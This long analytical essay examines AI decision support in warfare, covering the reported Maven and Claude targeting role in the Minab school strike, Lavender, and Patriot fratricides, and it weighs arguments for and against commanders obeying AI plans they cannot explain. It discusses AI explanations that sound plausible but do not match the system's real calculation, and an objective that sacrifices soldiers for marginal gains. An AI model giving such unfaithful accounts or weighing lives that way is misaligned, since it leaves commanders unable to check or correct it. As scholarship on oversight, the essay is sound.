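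The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, the headquarters running the American campaign, reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day with help from Anthropic's language model Claude. A New York Times report carried in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, describes a smaller role for Claude, saying that it works with Maven but does not directly create targets.

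Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Nobody has published how long those decisions took. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people had each spent a 12-hour shift reviewing them, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. Central Command presumably had more reviewers than that, and they may have examined many of the sites before the war, though a review done in advance can go out of date.

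### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the number at 168.

The missiles were almost certainly American. CNN reporter Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the US military's own damage assessment pointed to US responsibility within a week. Publicly, the United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

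A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that neither a stray missile nor damage from the attack on the base could explain the destruction. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission's findings are not binding, and the US government did not answer its requests for information.

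Aiming at the building does not mean the Americans knew it was a school. The land had once belonged to the military compound next door. According to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, summarised in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years, and some analysts had noticed. The Decoder reports that one of them flagged the change in 2019, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military. The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026) adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site to Central Command labelled as a military target. These accounts all rely on unnamed officials, but several news organisations have reported much the same error.

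The evidence about AI is more limited. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relates that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven included the site in its recommendations for the first day and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation.

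If a person did approve the strike, the approval failed to catch a mistake that a recent satellite image could have revealed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account from three sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". If both this account and Bloomberg's are right, people trusted a software recommendation of the site but ignored software warnings to check old intelligence. "Automation bias" describes only their trust in the recommendation, and they seem to have accepted whatever allowed the campaign to proceed quickly.

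Outdated databases can also cause disasters without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had placed a Yugoslav military office at the wrong address, and databases still showed the embassy at the site it had left three years earlier. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target and tried to pass them on. Minab might also have happened without Maven. Maven may have added speed, since it cut the work of drawing up target lists from hours to minutes, and it may have made the target look as if it had been checked. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

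Central Command and Palantir, the company behind Maven, have since made dozens of changes to the system. It can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases, so the next reviewer may again have to choose between heeding an alert and meeting a deadline.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and, early in the war that began in October 2023, marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm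 that the person was a man.

At that rate, checking every marked person would take about 206 hours. The table compares this with slower reviews, assuming 20 people each work ten hours a day.

| Time per person | Total hours for 37,000 people | Days for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 15 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 185 |

These totals are upper limits, because marking a person did not mean that anyone would approve a strike. Even at these totals, a small team could have given each person a five-minute check in about two weeks. The officer who gave the 20-second figure also described handling dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, fifty targets would have taken about 17 minutes, so the number of names alone doesn't explain why the checks were so short.

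The officers also said that a manual check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Confirming that a target was male would have left nearly all the wrongly marked men on the list.

The Israeli military disputed the account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said military rules required analysts to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim about approvals in seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

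The disagreement is partly factual, and outsiders cannot settle it without the military's records. Officers may also have skipped an independent examination that the rules required. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the people who examined individual names may not have made the most important decision. A commander who lowers the required confidence from, say, 90% to 80% adds many names to the list at once, and each reviewer then works from that longer list.

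Shereshevsky worries more about the volume of targets than about reviewers deferring to the machine. In his illustration, analysts working without AI might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while a system could produce 50 a day. An army that used to hold back for lack of targets could then destroy far more without breaking the law. At those rates, analysts with 2,000 hours a year to check targets could spend 20 hours on each one without AI, but less than seven minutes on each with it.

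### Vincennes and Patriot

Two older cases involve missile crews who had only minutes to decide. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew thought an enemy fighter was diving towards them. The Navy's inquiry found from the recordings of Aegis, the ship's combat system, that the aircraft had been climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members had called out that it was descending.

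The inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Operators also had to compare successive altitude figures on a small display, in the middle of a battle, to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's software classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile attacking the battery, and the crew fired. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

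The Tornado's crew could not easily have prevented this, because the equipment that should have identified their aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to the British board of inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But waiting would have seemed reckless to a crew who believed a missile was coming at them.

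Always trusting the machine would have saved the airliner but not the two jets, and always trusting the crew's own judgement might have had the opposite result. In each case the crew needed a second source of information and time to use it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that Patriot operators had been taught to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. But the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties in that campaign, and Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

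### The rules on human judgement

The best-known American rule on human control of autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version in May 2026 as part of US policy on human oversight. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define an appropriate level by time spent or evidence examined, and it doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

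Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, so it does not apply to a program that only recommends a plan and does not select or fire at targets. A commander could leave a company at a bridge on such a program's advice without raising any question under the directive, unless the plan also used an autonomous weapon.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, applies more broadly, to military AI in general, including decision support. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding. If CNN's sources are right, training would also have done little at Minab, because the staff already had warnings but lacked the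 time or willingness to act on them.

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) reports that senators are trying to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but that important gaps remain in civilian protection. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Another possible limit is the conditions companies set on the use of their AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that label in September 2026, as The Next Web reported.

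### From approving targets to approving a sacrifice

A headquarters planning a campaign should be able to give a proposed sacrifice far more attention than a reviewer gives one target out of a thousand. A planning system would recommend few sacrifices, and the staff might have hours or days to consider each. Time pressure is less of a problem than it was in the Patriot battery, at least until the enemy breaks through and the commander has only minutes to decide.

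The staff could use those hours to check the facts behind the plan. In the bridge example, the system may assume that the company has 120 soldiers and enough anti-tank missiles for 36 hours. If a database still lists missiles that the company fired last week, that is the same kind of error as the one at Minab, but the staff can find it by radioing the soldiers who would stay behind. Target reviewers lack this check; nobody in the Minab school, for example, could tell Central Command that its records were wrong. The check works only if someone asks the soldiers before the order is final and they feel able to answer honestly.

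The forecast is harder to check because it depends on what the enemy will do. More time may let the staff think of another plan, but they would still have to take much of the forecast on trust. A long review could also make the commander more confident in a forecast that nobody has been able to verify.

Because a sacrifice is rarely the best choice, a planning system can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong most of the time when it recommends one. Suppose that a system advises on 1,000 decisions, that a sacrifice is the best choice in five of them, and that the system recognises all five. If it also wrongly recommends a sacrifice in 1% of the other 995, it will make about ten bad recommendations alongside the five good ones. About two-thirds of the sacrifices it recommended would then be mistakes, even though it was right in 99% of its decisions. A commander therefore needs to know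 how often the system's recommended sacrifices have turned out to be sound, but no army has the records to work this out.

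## Moral arguments: should a commander follow a plan she cannot explain?

Suppose the staff have radioed the company, counted its missiles and found no error in the facts behind the system's plan. They still can't see why holding the bridge for 36 hours would raise the campaign's chance of success from 55% to 70%. Simpson argues that, under certain conditions, the commander has a moral duty to give the order.

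### The argument for a duty to comply

In outline, Simpson reasons as follows:

1. A planning system's most valuable advice will often look wrong to experts.
2. A commander who follows such advice makes some of her soldiers safer and puts others in more danger.
3. Soldiers accepted high personal risk when they joined, and once deployed they cannot bargain over it.
4. A commander's core task is to achieve her objective with as little risk as possible to her personnel and to civilians. She may not accept a worse result for the sake of "softer" values, such as being able to explain a decision.
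5. Therefore, if a system's plan does this better, and the army knows that it does, commanders "have a duty to comply".

Simpson supports the fourth step by comparing war with medicine. Some ethicists object to AI diagnosis because patients should share in decisions about their treatment. A patient is entitled to refuse a treatment that nobody can explain, even if she recovers less well as a result. But a commander who refuses an unexplained plan is deciding for other people, whose lives are at stake.

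Simpson makes a fair point about whose lives are at stake, but he treats an explanation as a comfort to the commander. Staff officers also use explanations to find mistakes. If the system could report that its plan depends on the river being too deep to cross upstream, an engineer who waded across yesterday could object. A commander who insists on reasons may be trying to reduce the risk to her soldiers, which is part of the duty Simpson describes. His argument is strongest against a commander who has checked everything she can and still refuses because she cannot explain the plan.

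### Advice that looks wrong

Simpson expects the largest advantage to come from surprising plans because they can exploit the enemy's mistakes and throw him off balance. Hill and Blair go further, proposing as a general rule that the more creative an AI system's strategy is, the harder it will be for commanders to understand at first. Both arguments rely heavily on games, especially Move 37.

However, some excellent advice surprises people without looking wrong. If a system suggested blowing up the bridge so that everyone could withdraw, the staff would quickly see why. Most of a system's value might also come from routine improvements, such as sending fuel by a better route. Nobody has measured how much of a planning system's value comes from advice that experts would reject.

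Advice that looks wrong can still be bad, even if the best advice usually looks wrong. Suppose a system produces 1,000 plans. Of these, 30 are brilliant but look wrong to the staff, 40 contain serious errors and also look wrong, and the rest look fine. A plan that looks wrong then has a 43% chance of being brilliant (30 out of 70). If the staff can discard half of the plans with errors by checking facts, the chance rises to 60% (30 out of 50).

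An odd-looking plan can be worth following even if it has only a 43% chance of being brilliant. If a brilliant plan would save 100 lives and a mistaken one would lose 50, following every odd-looking plan would save about 14 lives per plan on average. But this example makes the gain twice as large as the loss, which a commander considering a sacrifice can't assume.

### Who bears the danger

The bridge example shows how unevenly a plan can shift risk. Suppose the commander has 4,000 soldiers, and 95 of the 105 expected deaths under the system's plan are in the company of 120. Suppose also that the 600 further deaths after a failed campaign would be spread evenly among everyone still alive.

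| Risk of death | Staff's plan | System's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier in the company | 7.8% | 80% |
| Any other soldier | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Average for the force | 7.8% | 7.1% |

A soldier who cared only about surviving, and didn't yet know which company would stay behind, would prefer the system's plan. Once the commander named the company, its members would all prefer the staff's plan. If soldiers could withdraw their consent at that point, an army could hardly ever leave a rearguard, and most soldiers might be less safe over a whole war. This is a good reason to agree with Simpson that the consent that counts is the consent soldiers give when they join.

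Lower average risk is a weaker reason to follow the plan if the same people keep losing. A program that maximises the chance of victory will tend to sacrifice the unit that will be least useful later, which may well be the one with the worst training or the oldest equipment. In a long war, reservists could be left to hold one bridge after another. They could hardly have agreed in advance to a policy that raised their own risk, even if it lowered the average. Human commanders also do this, as Wagner's did with convicts at Bakhmut. With software, an army could at least count how often it had recommended leaving each unit behind.

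Superiors also have a duty to expose soldiers only to necessary danger. If the commander can't tell whether the company's stand would help the campaign, she can't tell whether the danger is necessary. Whether this duty supports or forbids the order depends on whether the system is right.

### What an army can know

Most of the argument therefore depends on the word "known". Strictly, it means that the army knows this particular plan is better than the staff's. Simpson rules this out, because nobody can know how the two plans compare, either beforehand or afterwards. On this reading, a commander never has a duty to comply.

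Simpson more likely means that the army knows the system's plans are better in general. He writes that a commander who faces a surprising recommendation has only the system's overall reliability to guide her. Doctors can often get this knowledge because a hospital can compare results across thousands of patients. An army would need about 160 similar campaigns under each plan to make the same comparison. Exercises provide far more data, but only about opponents who are playing the enemy. Simpson accepts that the real enemy will keep adapting, so the commander has to decide repeatedly during a war whether to trust the system.

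Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, doubts that a reliability score is the right kind of evidence. It works for a program that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can go and look at the vehicle. It helps least with plans and predictions of what the enemy intends, because the best available plan may fail and one based on a coincidence in the data may succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. More data helps to solve puzzles but cannot remove the uncertainty from mysteries.

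The question of how long a company can hold a bridge falls somewhere in between. It will have a right answer on the day, but that answer depends partly on decisions the enemy hasn't made yet.

Pfaff would instead judge whether the staff and their software together fit the situation they face. The staff should ask whether the system's picture of the battlefield is accurate, whether its explanation of events is plausible, and whether it changes its assessment when events contradict it. They should ask again at each decision, so that they notice when the system's output starts to diverge from reality. Pfaff compares such a force to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. The advice is sensible for a campaign of many small decisions, where an army can survive a few bad forecasts. But the company at the bridge has no relief coming, and a single bad forecast may destroy it.

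Commanders also have a statistical reason to distrust the estimated chance of success attached to a recommended plan. Suppose a system compares 20 plans that all have a true 60% chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by five percentage points in either direction. The highest estimate will average 69%, and the system will recommend that plan only because of an error in its favor. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It affects people too, but a staff comparing three such plans would overestimate the top-rated one by only about four points on average. Software that can generate hundreds of options makes the problem worse unless its designers correct for it.

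An error of that size would reverse the decision about the bridge. On the system's own figures, its plan leads to 285 expected deaths and the staff's to 310, but the system's plan is no longer better if the true chance of success is below about 66%. At 60%, it leads to 345 expected deaths, so the commander would give up the company and, on average, lose more soldiers overall.

She should apply the same doubt to her staff. Their 55% is also an estimate, and if the true figure is 50%, their plan results in 340 deaths. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, shaped by memory, fear and lack of time. A commander can know why her staff prefer a plan without knowing that it will work.

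Filler nevertheless sets a much stricter standard for the machine than Simpson does. Filler argues that a military may not use a system, however sophisticated, that it can't reliably understand in the circumstances it faces, and that a simpler, more predictable system may be morally better. A commander must treat a recommendation as an input to her own judgement. For Filler, acting on it without questioning it is no different from ordering fire based on an unverified report.

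This rule would forbid brilliant plans along with bad ones if it were applied without exceptions. Filler recognizes this drawback and argues that a commander may also have "dirty hands", meaning that she shares the guilt for harm she could have avoided, if she rejects a less proven AI option that could reasonably have protected civilians or friendly forces. Filler is discussing systems under rigorous constraints, and does not say how strong the evidence must be before refusal becomes the guiltier choice.

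Whether she should follow such a plan depends roughly on the size of its claimed advantage. Suppose the commander learns from exercises that the system overestimates its recommended plans' chances of success by about five points. She marks the bridge plan down to 65%, which means 315 expected deaths, five more than under the staff's plan, so she turns it down. If the system had estimated 85%, the same correction would leave 80% and 225 expected deaths, 85 fewer than under the staff's plan. Refusing that plan because nobody could explain it would be very hard to justify. Simpson's duty seems right in such a case, although it rests on good evidence rather than on knowledge.

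### Asking a second system

Hill and Blair accept that commanders will often be unable to get a reliable explanation in time, so they propose basing trust on agreement between AI systems. They take the idea from field artillery, in which a mission goes ahead only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a tolerance. Several AI systems with, for instance, different algorithms or training data would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if their answers matched closely enough. When the systems disagreed, people would investigate, much as gunners correct their aim after seeing where the first shell lands.

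Agreement between systems is worth less the more often they make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, 30 of the 70 odd-looking plans (43%) were brilliant and the other 40 were errors. Suppose a second system also proposes 24 of the brilliant plans. If it repeats only 4 of the errors, 24 of the 28 plans on which the systems agree are brilliant, or 86%. If it repeats 24 of the errors, only half of the agreed plans are brilliant, little better than the original 43%.

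These percentages change what the commander should do at the bridge. Suppose a brilliant plan has the 70% chance of success that the system estimates, but a mistaken one has only 50%.

| What the commander has to go on | Chance that the plan is brilliant | Chance that the campaign succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan looks wrong | 43% | 59% | 354 |
| A second system agrees, but repeats 60% of errors | 50% | 60% | 345 |
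| A second system agrees, and repeats 10% of errors | 86% | 67% | 302 |
| Staff's plan, for comparison | – | 55% | 310 |

Agreement between the two systems justifies leaving the company only in the third row, by a margin of eight lives. On these assumptions, the commander needs to be about 79% sure that the plan is sound, and agreement makes her that sure only if the second system repeats fewer than about 16% of the first one's errors.

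Hill and Blair give no figures for how often separately built systems make the same mistake, but there are reasons to expect it happens often. The method that beat KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, models from three rival companies never made a concession. Two systems can also rely on the same bad information. If both had used the database that still listed the school in Minab as a military site, both would probably have recommended striking it.

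The comparison with artillery is also imperfect. Firing solutions are numbers, so gunners can say exactly how far apart two of them are. If one system recommends that a company hold for 36 hours and another recommends that two companies hold for 24, it isn't obvious whether they agree. Gunners can also see where a shell lands and fire again, but a commander may not learn that a sacrifice was a mistake until she has lost the company.

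An army could fix some of this. It could give both systems problems with planted mistakes, such as a bridge too weak to carry tanks, and count how often both miss them. It could also ask the second system to estimate the value of the first one's plan instead of proposing its own. The second system didn't choose that plan for its high score, so its estimate would be largely free of the optimizer's curse. But requiring agreement can also lead an army to reject good plans. In the example, the second system fails to propose six of the 30 brilliant plans, and the staff who investigate those disagreements are the same people to whom the plans looked wrong.

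### Reasons for the company

So far the argument has been about which plan is likely to save more lives. A soldier in the company might accept every figure and still object that nobody can tell him why he has to stay.

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke 2023) connects this complaint with the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are not free if they live at the mercy of someone else's arbitrary power. A machine's power over people may always be arbitrary, because a machine cannot exchange reasons with them. But Sparrow and Henschke doubt that this distinguishes machines from human officers. Soldiers are arguably already subject to their superiors' arbitrary power, and military necessity may sometimes require orders that a commander could not justify to her subordinates in terms of their own interests.

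In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast by Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Sparrow illustrates the lack of reasons with a hypothetical soldier at a checkpoint. When asked what he is doing there, the soldier answers, "A computer told me to be here." Sparrow expects the population of an occupied territory to react badly to this. He adds that computers will not be able to explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag.

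The commander at the bridge can tell the company what it has to do, how many of its members she expects to die, what the other plan was and why she trusts the system. She can't tell them why 36 hours at this bridge matters so much. Officers often withhold that kind of reason from soldiers to keep it from the enemy, but somebody at headquarters knows it and can tell the families after the war. If the plan came from a system that nobody understands, the families may never learn the reason.

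That is a real loss, and it gives commanders a reason to choose an explainable plan when two plans have similar expected results. It is harder to accept as a reason for letting more soldiers die. If the system's figures are right, refusing its plan would lead to 25 more deaths on average, though the commander could explain each death better.

Asking the system to write out its reasons could make matters worse. Hill and Blair warn that the explanation may be plausible and comforting but have little to do with the system's actual calculation. A commander who passed on such an explanation in good faith would be sending soldiers to their deaths with a false account of why. She would do better to admit that she doesn't fully understand the plan.

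### Soldiers as pieces

Kant held that we must treat people as ends and never solely as means. Sparrow and Henschke find it hard to see how a machine could show people the respect this demands. They imagine an AI general that uses humans as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful robot.

Sparrow and Henschke separate two worries about machines commanding soldiers. The first is that machines will waste lives, and evidence that their plans win battles and protect soldiers should eventually settle it. The second is that human lives should never depend on a machine's decision, whatever the results. But human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, and soldiers consent to this when they enlist. They conclude that command by machines isn't very different, morally, from command by people. They still sense something wrong in it, because an army that lets machines command people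 appears to rank the machines above them.

The objection has more force against some plans than others. Suppose that in a variant of the plan, a relief force tries to reach the company after 36 hours. This saves 40 of the company on average but lowers the campaign's chance of success from 70% to 69%. Expected deaths fall from 285 to 251. A system that maximises the chance of success would still recommend leaving the company without relief, giving up 40 soldiers for one percentage point. That is treating people as pieces, and the commander can check for it without understanding the rest of the plan. She can ask how much rescuing the company would reduce the chance of success, and she should be very reluctant to give an order until she has an answer.

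A human planner who ignored the relief force would deserve the same criticism. The fault is in the objective, which designers could change so that the system counts the deaths. Some people would think that even a well-designed system has no right to weigh soldiers' lives. But at the bridge the commander gives the order, and she can care about the company as the system can't. Whether her care matters morally depends on how she acts on it, and if she always approves the recommended plan, it makes no difference to the soldiers who die.

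### Caution and boldness

Some officers fear that machines will be too careful. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Antonio Salinas and David Gioe describe three successful gambles that they believe a decision-support system would have advised against. At Marathon in 490 BCE, about 10,000 Athenians and their allies left the high ground and charged a Persian army of more than 20,000. At Gettysburg in 1863, a Union regiment of barely 350 men had almost run out of ammunition, so its colonel ordered a bayonet charge. In June 1944, Eisenhower launched the Normandy landings during a short break in a storm.

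No system advised any of these commanders, so we can only guess what one would have recommended. A program given the information that the regiment had no cartridges left might well have rated a charge as more likely to succeed than holding the line. Game-playing programs can play aggressively. AlphaZero sacrifices its queen, and OpenAI Five attacked with heroes that human players would have pulled back. Simpson expects military systems to be neutral about risk, with neither the soldier's fear of death nor the taste for danger found in elite units.

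The Modern War Institute article concedes much of this. Gallipoli and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union were also bold, and both failed, but people remember the gambles that worked. Better information may also give commanders the confidence to take risks. The more lasting concern is that an army that values protecting its troops above completing its missions will build that preference into its software. If an inquiry into a failed operation then uses the system's warning as evidence against the commander, other commanders will learn not to overrule the system.

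The same pressure could also lead commanders to accept sacrifices. If the army's system recommends leaving the company and the commander refuses, an inquiry could cite the 70% against her after a defeat. For now, though, refusing is probably safer for her career. Simpson notes that a commander who follows her own judgement can defend it by the accepted standards of her profession, while one who follows a strange plan can point only to the machine's record.

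A duty to comply would also bind a commander who wants to take more risk than the system recommends. If she must leave the company behind whenever a well-tested system recommends it, she must also withdraw whenever the system advises against a stand, even if she is sure the stand would succeed. Anyone who admires Eisenhower's decision to ignore the safer advice should hesitate before accepting a general duty to obey better calculations, though remembering Gallipoli may make that duty more attractive.

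### Taking orders from a machine

Military writers often compare teams of people and machines to a centaur, with a human head directing a powerful body. Sparrow and Henschke think many future teams will be more like the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body. Software is already good at choosing targets and setting priorities, while robots still struggle with mud, forests and loading ammunition, so officers are easier to replace than infantrymen. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with algorithms deciding which items people fetch.

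Machines could end up in command without any government deciding to put them there. If a system is usually right and has more information about the battlefield than any soldier, people who overrule it may endanger themselves and those around them, so its advice gradually acquires the force of an order. Simpson's duty to comply would complete this change, because a commander would have to follow every recommendation from an approved system. He accepts that she would have little left to do after confirming that the system suited the situation.

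Sparrow and Henschke don't treat this as a decisive objection. Commanders owe it to their troops to avoid needless risk, and machine direction could prevent friendly fire and let units strike before the enemy does. A country fighting for a just cause also has strong moral reasons to field the most powerful force it can. They see a clash between Kantian and consequentialist moral intuitions, and think it far from clear that those responsible for winning wars should resist machine direction. They also point out that anyone who thinks it wrong for machines to give people orders will struggle to defend letting machines kill people.

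Human review also has drawbacks. War Room (2026), an online publication of the US Army War College, raises the possibility that adding people to systems built to run at machine speed will make those systems work less well. This is a serious argument when the task is shooting down missiles, but it is much weaker at the bridge, where the commander has hours and deciding in seconds would not help.

The commander can use those hours to test the plan even if she doesn't understand it. Her staff can check its facts, look for an option it missed, ask what would be lost in a rescue and get a second estimate. If they find nothing wrong, her approval means something even though she can't explain the plan. If they have no time for any of these checks, she is doing little more than carrying out the AI's decision.

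### When the people given up are citizens

Early in *The Age of AI* (2021), Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher suggest that commanders might defer to an AI system that would sacrifice some citizens to save a larger number, according to Marc Rotenberg's review, "Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope", in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Rotenberg objects to the book's general readiness to accept machine decisions without explanation, but adds that it later proposes a more reasoned approach to strategic defence.

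Simpson's argument can't simply carry over to this case, because it depends on soldiers having agreed to face danger under orders, and the people of a town have made no such agreement. Like the patient who refuses an unexplained treatment, they have a claim to decide which risks they will run, even when an army is nearby. Anyone defending the sacrifice can appeal only to the number of lives saved, and many people reject the idea that saving more lives always justifies sacrificing others.

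Forecasts of civilian deaths are also likely to be less certain. A commander usually knows how many soldiers are in a company, but the number of civilians who will die in an abandoned town depends on how many flee and how the enemy treats those who stay. If a system forecasts 200 deaths in the town if the army abandons it and 300 elsewhere if the army defends it, abandoning the town saves no lives overall if the first figure is 100 too low. A commander who would leave a company at a bridge for a small expected gain in lives should want a much larger gain before she gives up a town, and should first use whatever time she has to get its people out.

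## Legal texts: how the law of armed conflict judges a sacrifice

The law of armed conflict mainly protects civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, so it puts few limits on how an army risks the lives of its own troops. A commander therefore has far more law to consider when giving up a town than when giving up a company of soldiers.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind every state. The most detailed rules on civilians come from the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Protocol I. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These states must still follow any of its rules that have become customary law, which means that states generally observe them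 and regard them as binding. Proportionality is one of these rules. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has fewer members, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members.

### The commander's own soldiers

None of these treaties forbids a commander from ordering a unit to hold its position until the enemy destroys it. The proportionality rule covers only harm to civilians, so the 95 soldiers expected to die in the company at the bridge do not count under it. A government could lawfully give the Calais garrison the same order today.

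The law still protects sacrificed soldiers if they surrender. Articles 40 and 41 of Protocol I forbid the enemy to order that there be no survivors or to attack anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender. National law determines whether the soldiers' own army may punish them for surrendering too early.

The First Geneva Convention adds duties towards the wounded. Article 15 obliges each side to search for and collect them without delay, and to arrange local ceasefires for this when circumstances permit. Under Article 12, an army that has to abandon its wounded to the enemy must leave some medical staff and supplies with them, as far as military considerations permit. A program that maximises the chance of victory might send every medic with the main force because they would be more useful later in the campaign. The commander would need a better reason than that to leave the company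 without medics.

These duties probably don't oblige her to send the relief force that would save 40 of the company, because they concern the wounded rather than soldiers still fighting.

### Civilians on the commander's own side

Article 58 of Protocol I requires each side to protect the civilians under its control from the effects of enemy attacks. It must try to move them away from military objectives, avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. These duties apply only "to the maximum extent feasible", and states generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A government that withheld a warning from a city to protect an intelligence source, as Churchill does in the false story about Coventry, could argue that no warning was feasible.

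The ban on human shields in Article 51(7) is stricter. An army may not use the presence or movement of civilians to shield military objectives or to help or hinder military operations. If it does, the enemy must still meet its duties towards those civilians.

This ban could apply to a commander who relies on an unexplained plan. Suppose a system recommends withdrawing from a town but leaving its people there. The plan might work because refugees would otherwise block the army's roads, and leaving the residents could then be lawful if evacuation isn't feasible. It might also work because the enemy will hesitate to shell a town full of civilians, giving the army time to dig in behind it, in which case the civilians are shields. The orders could be identical in both cases, but the staff could tell them apart by running the forecast again with the town empty and the roads clear. If the chance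 of success drops, the plan depends on the civilians being there.

An army may also want to destroy food so that an invader cannot use it. Article 54 forbids destroying food, crops, livestock or water supplies to deny them to civilians or the enemy. Its fifth paragraph allows a state to do this when defending its national territory, but only in areas the state still controls and only where imperative military necessity requires it. An order that would be lawful in an army's own country could therefore be unlawful abroad.

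Article 59 allows a government to declare a town near the front undefended and open to occupation, which bars the enemy from attacking it. All combatants and mobile weapons must have left, and nobody in the town may commit hostile acts. A commander who plans to ambush the enemy in the streets can't claim this protection for the town.

If she later counter-attacks the town, the rules on attacks apply in full even though its people are her fellow citizens, because Article 49 extends those rules to a state's own territory under enemy control. In *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel reports that several of the about 20 experts at a 2016 meeting held that "a life is a life", so a civilian's death counts the same whichever side the civilian is associated with. The only exception anyone at the meeting proposed was to give extra weight to medical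 staff.

### Attacks that harm civilians

Suppose the plan for the bridge also calls for artillery to shell enemy troops when they gather in a village at the far end before each assault. The company cannot hold without this shelling, which is expected to kill 25 civilians. The staff's plan does not include shelling the village.

The shelling counts as an attack even though the company is defending, because Article 49 covers violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence". Article 48 requires the commander to distinguish between civilians and combatants and to direct her operations only against military objectives. She may aim at the troops and their vehicles, but Article 51 forbids treating the whole village as a single target if the enemy's positions in it are clearly separate.

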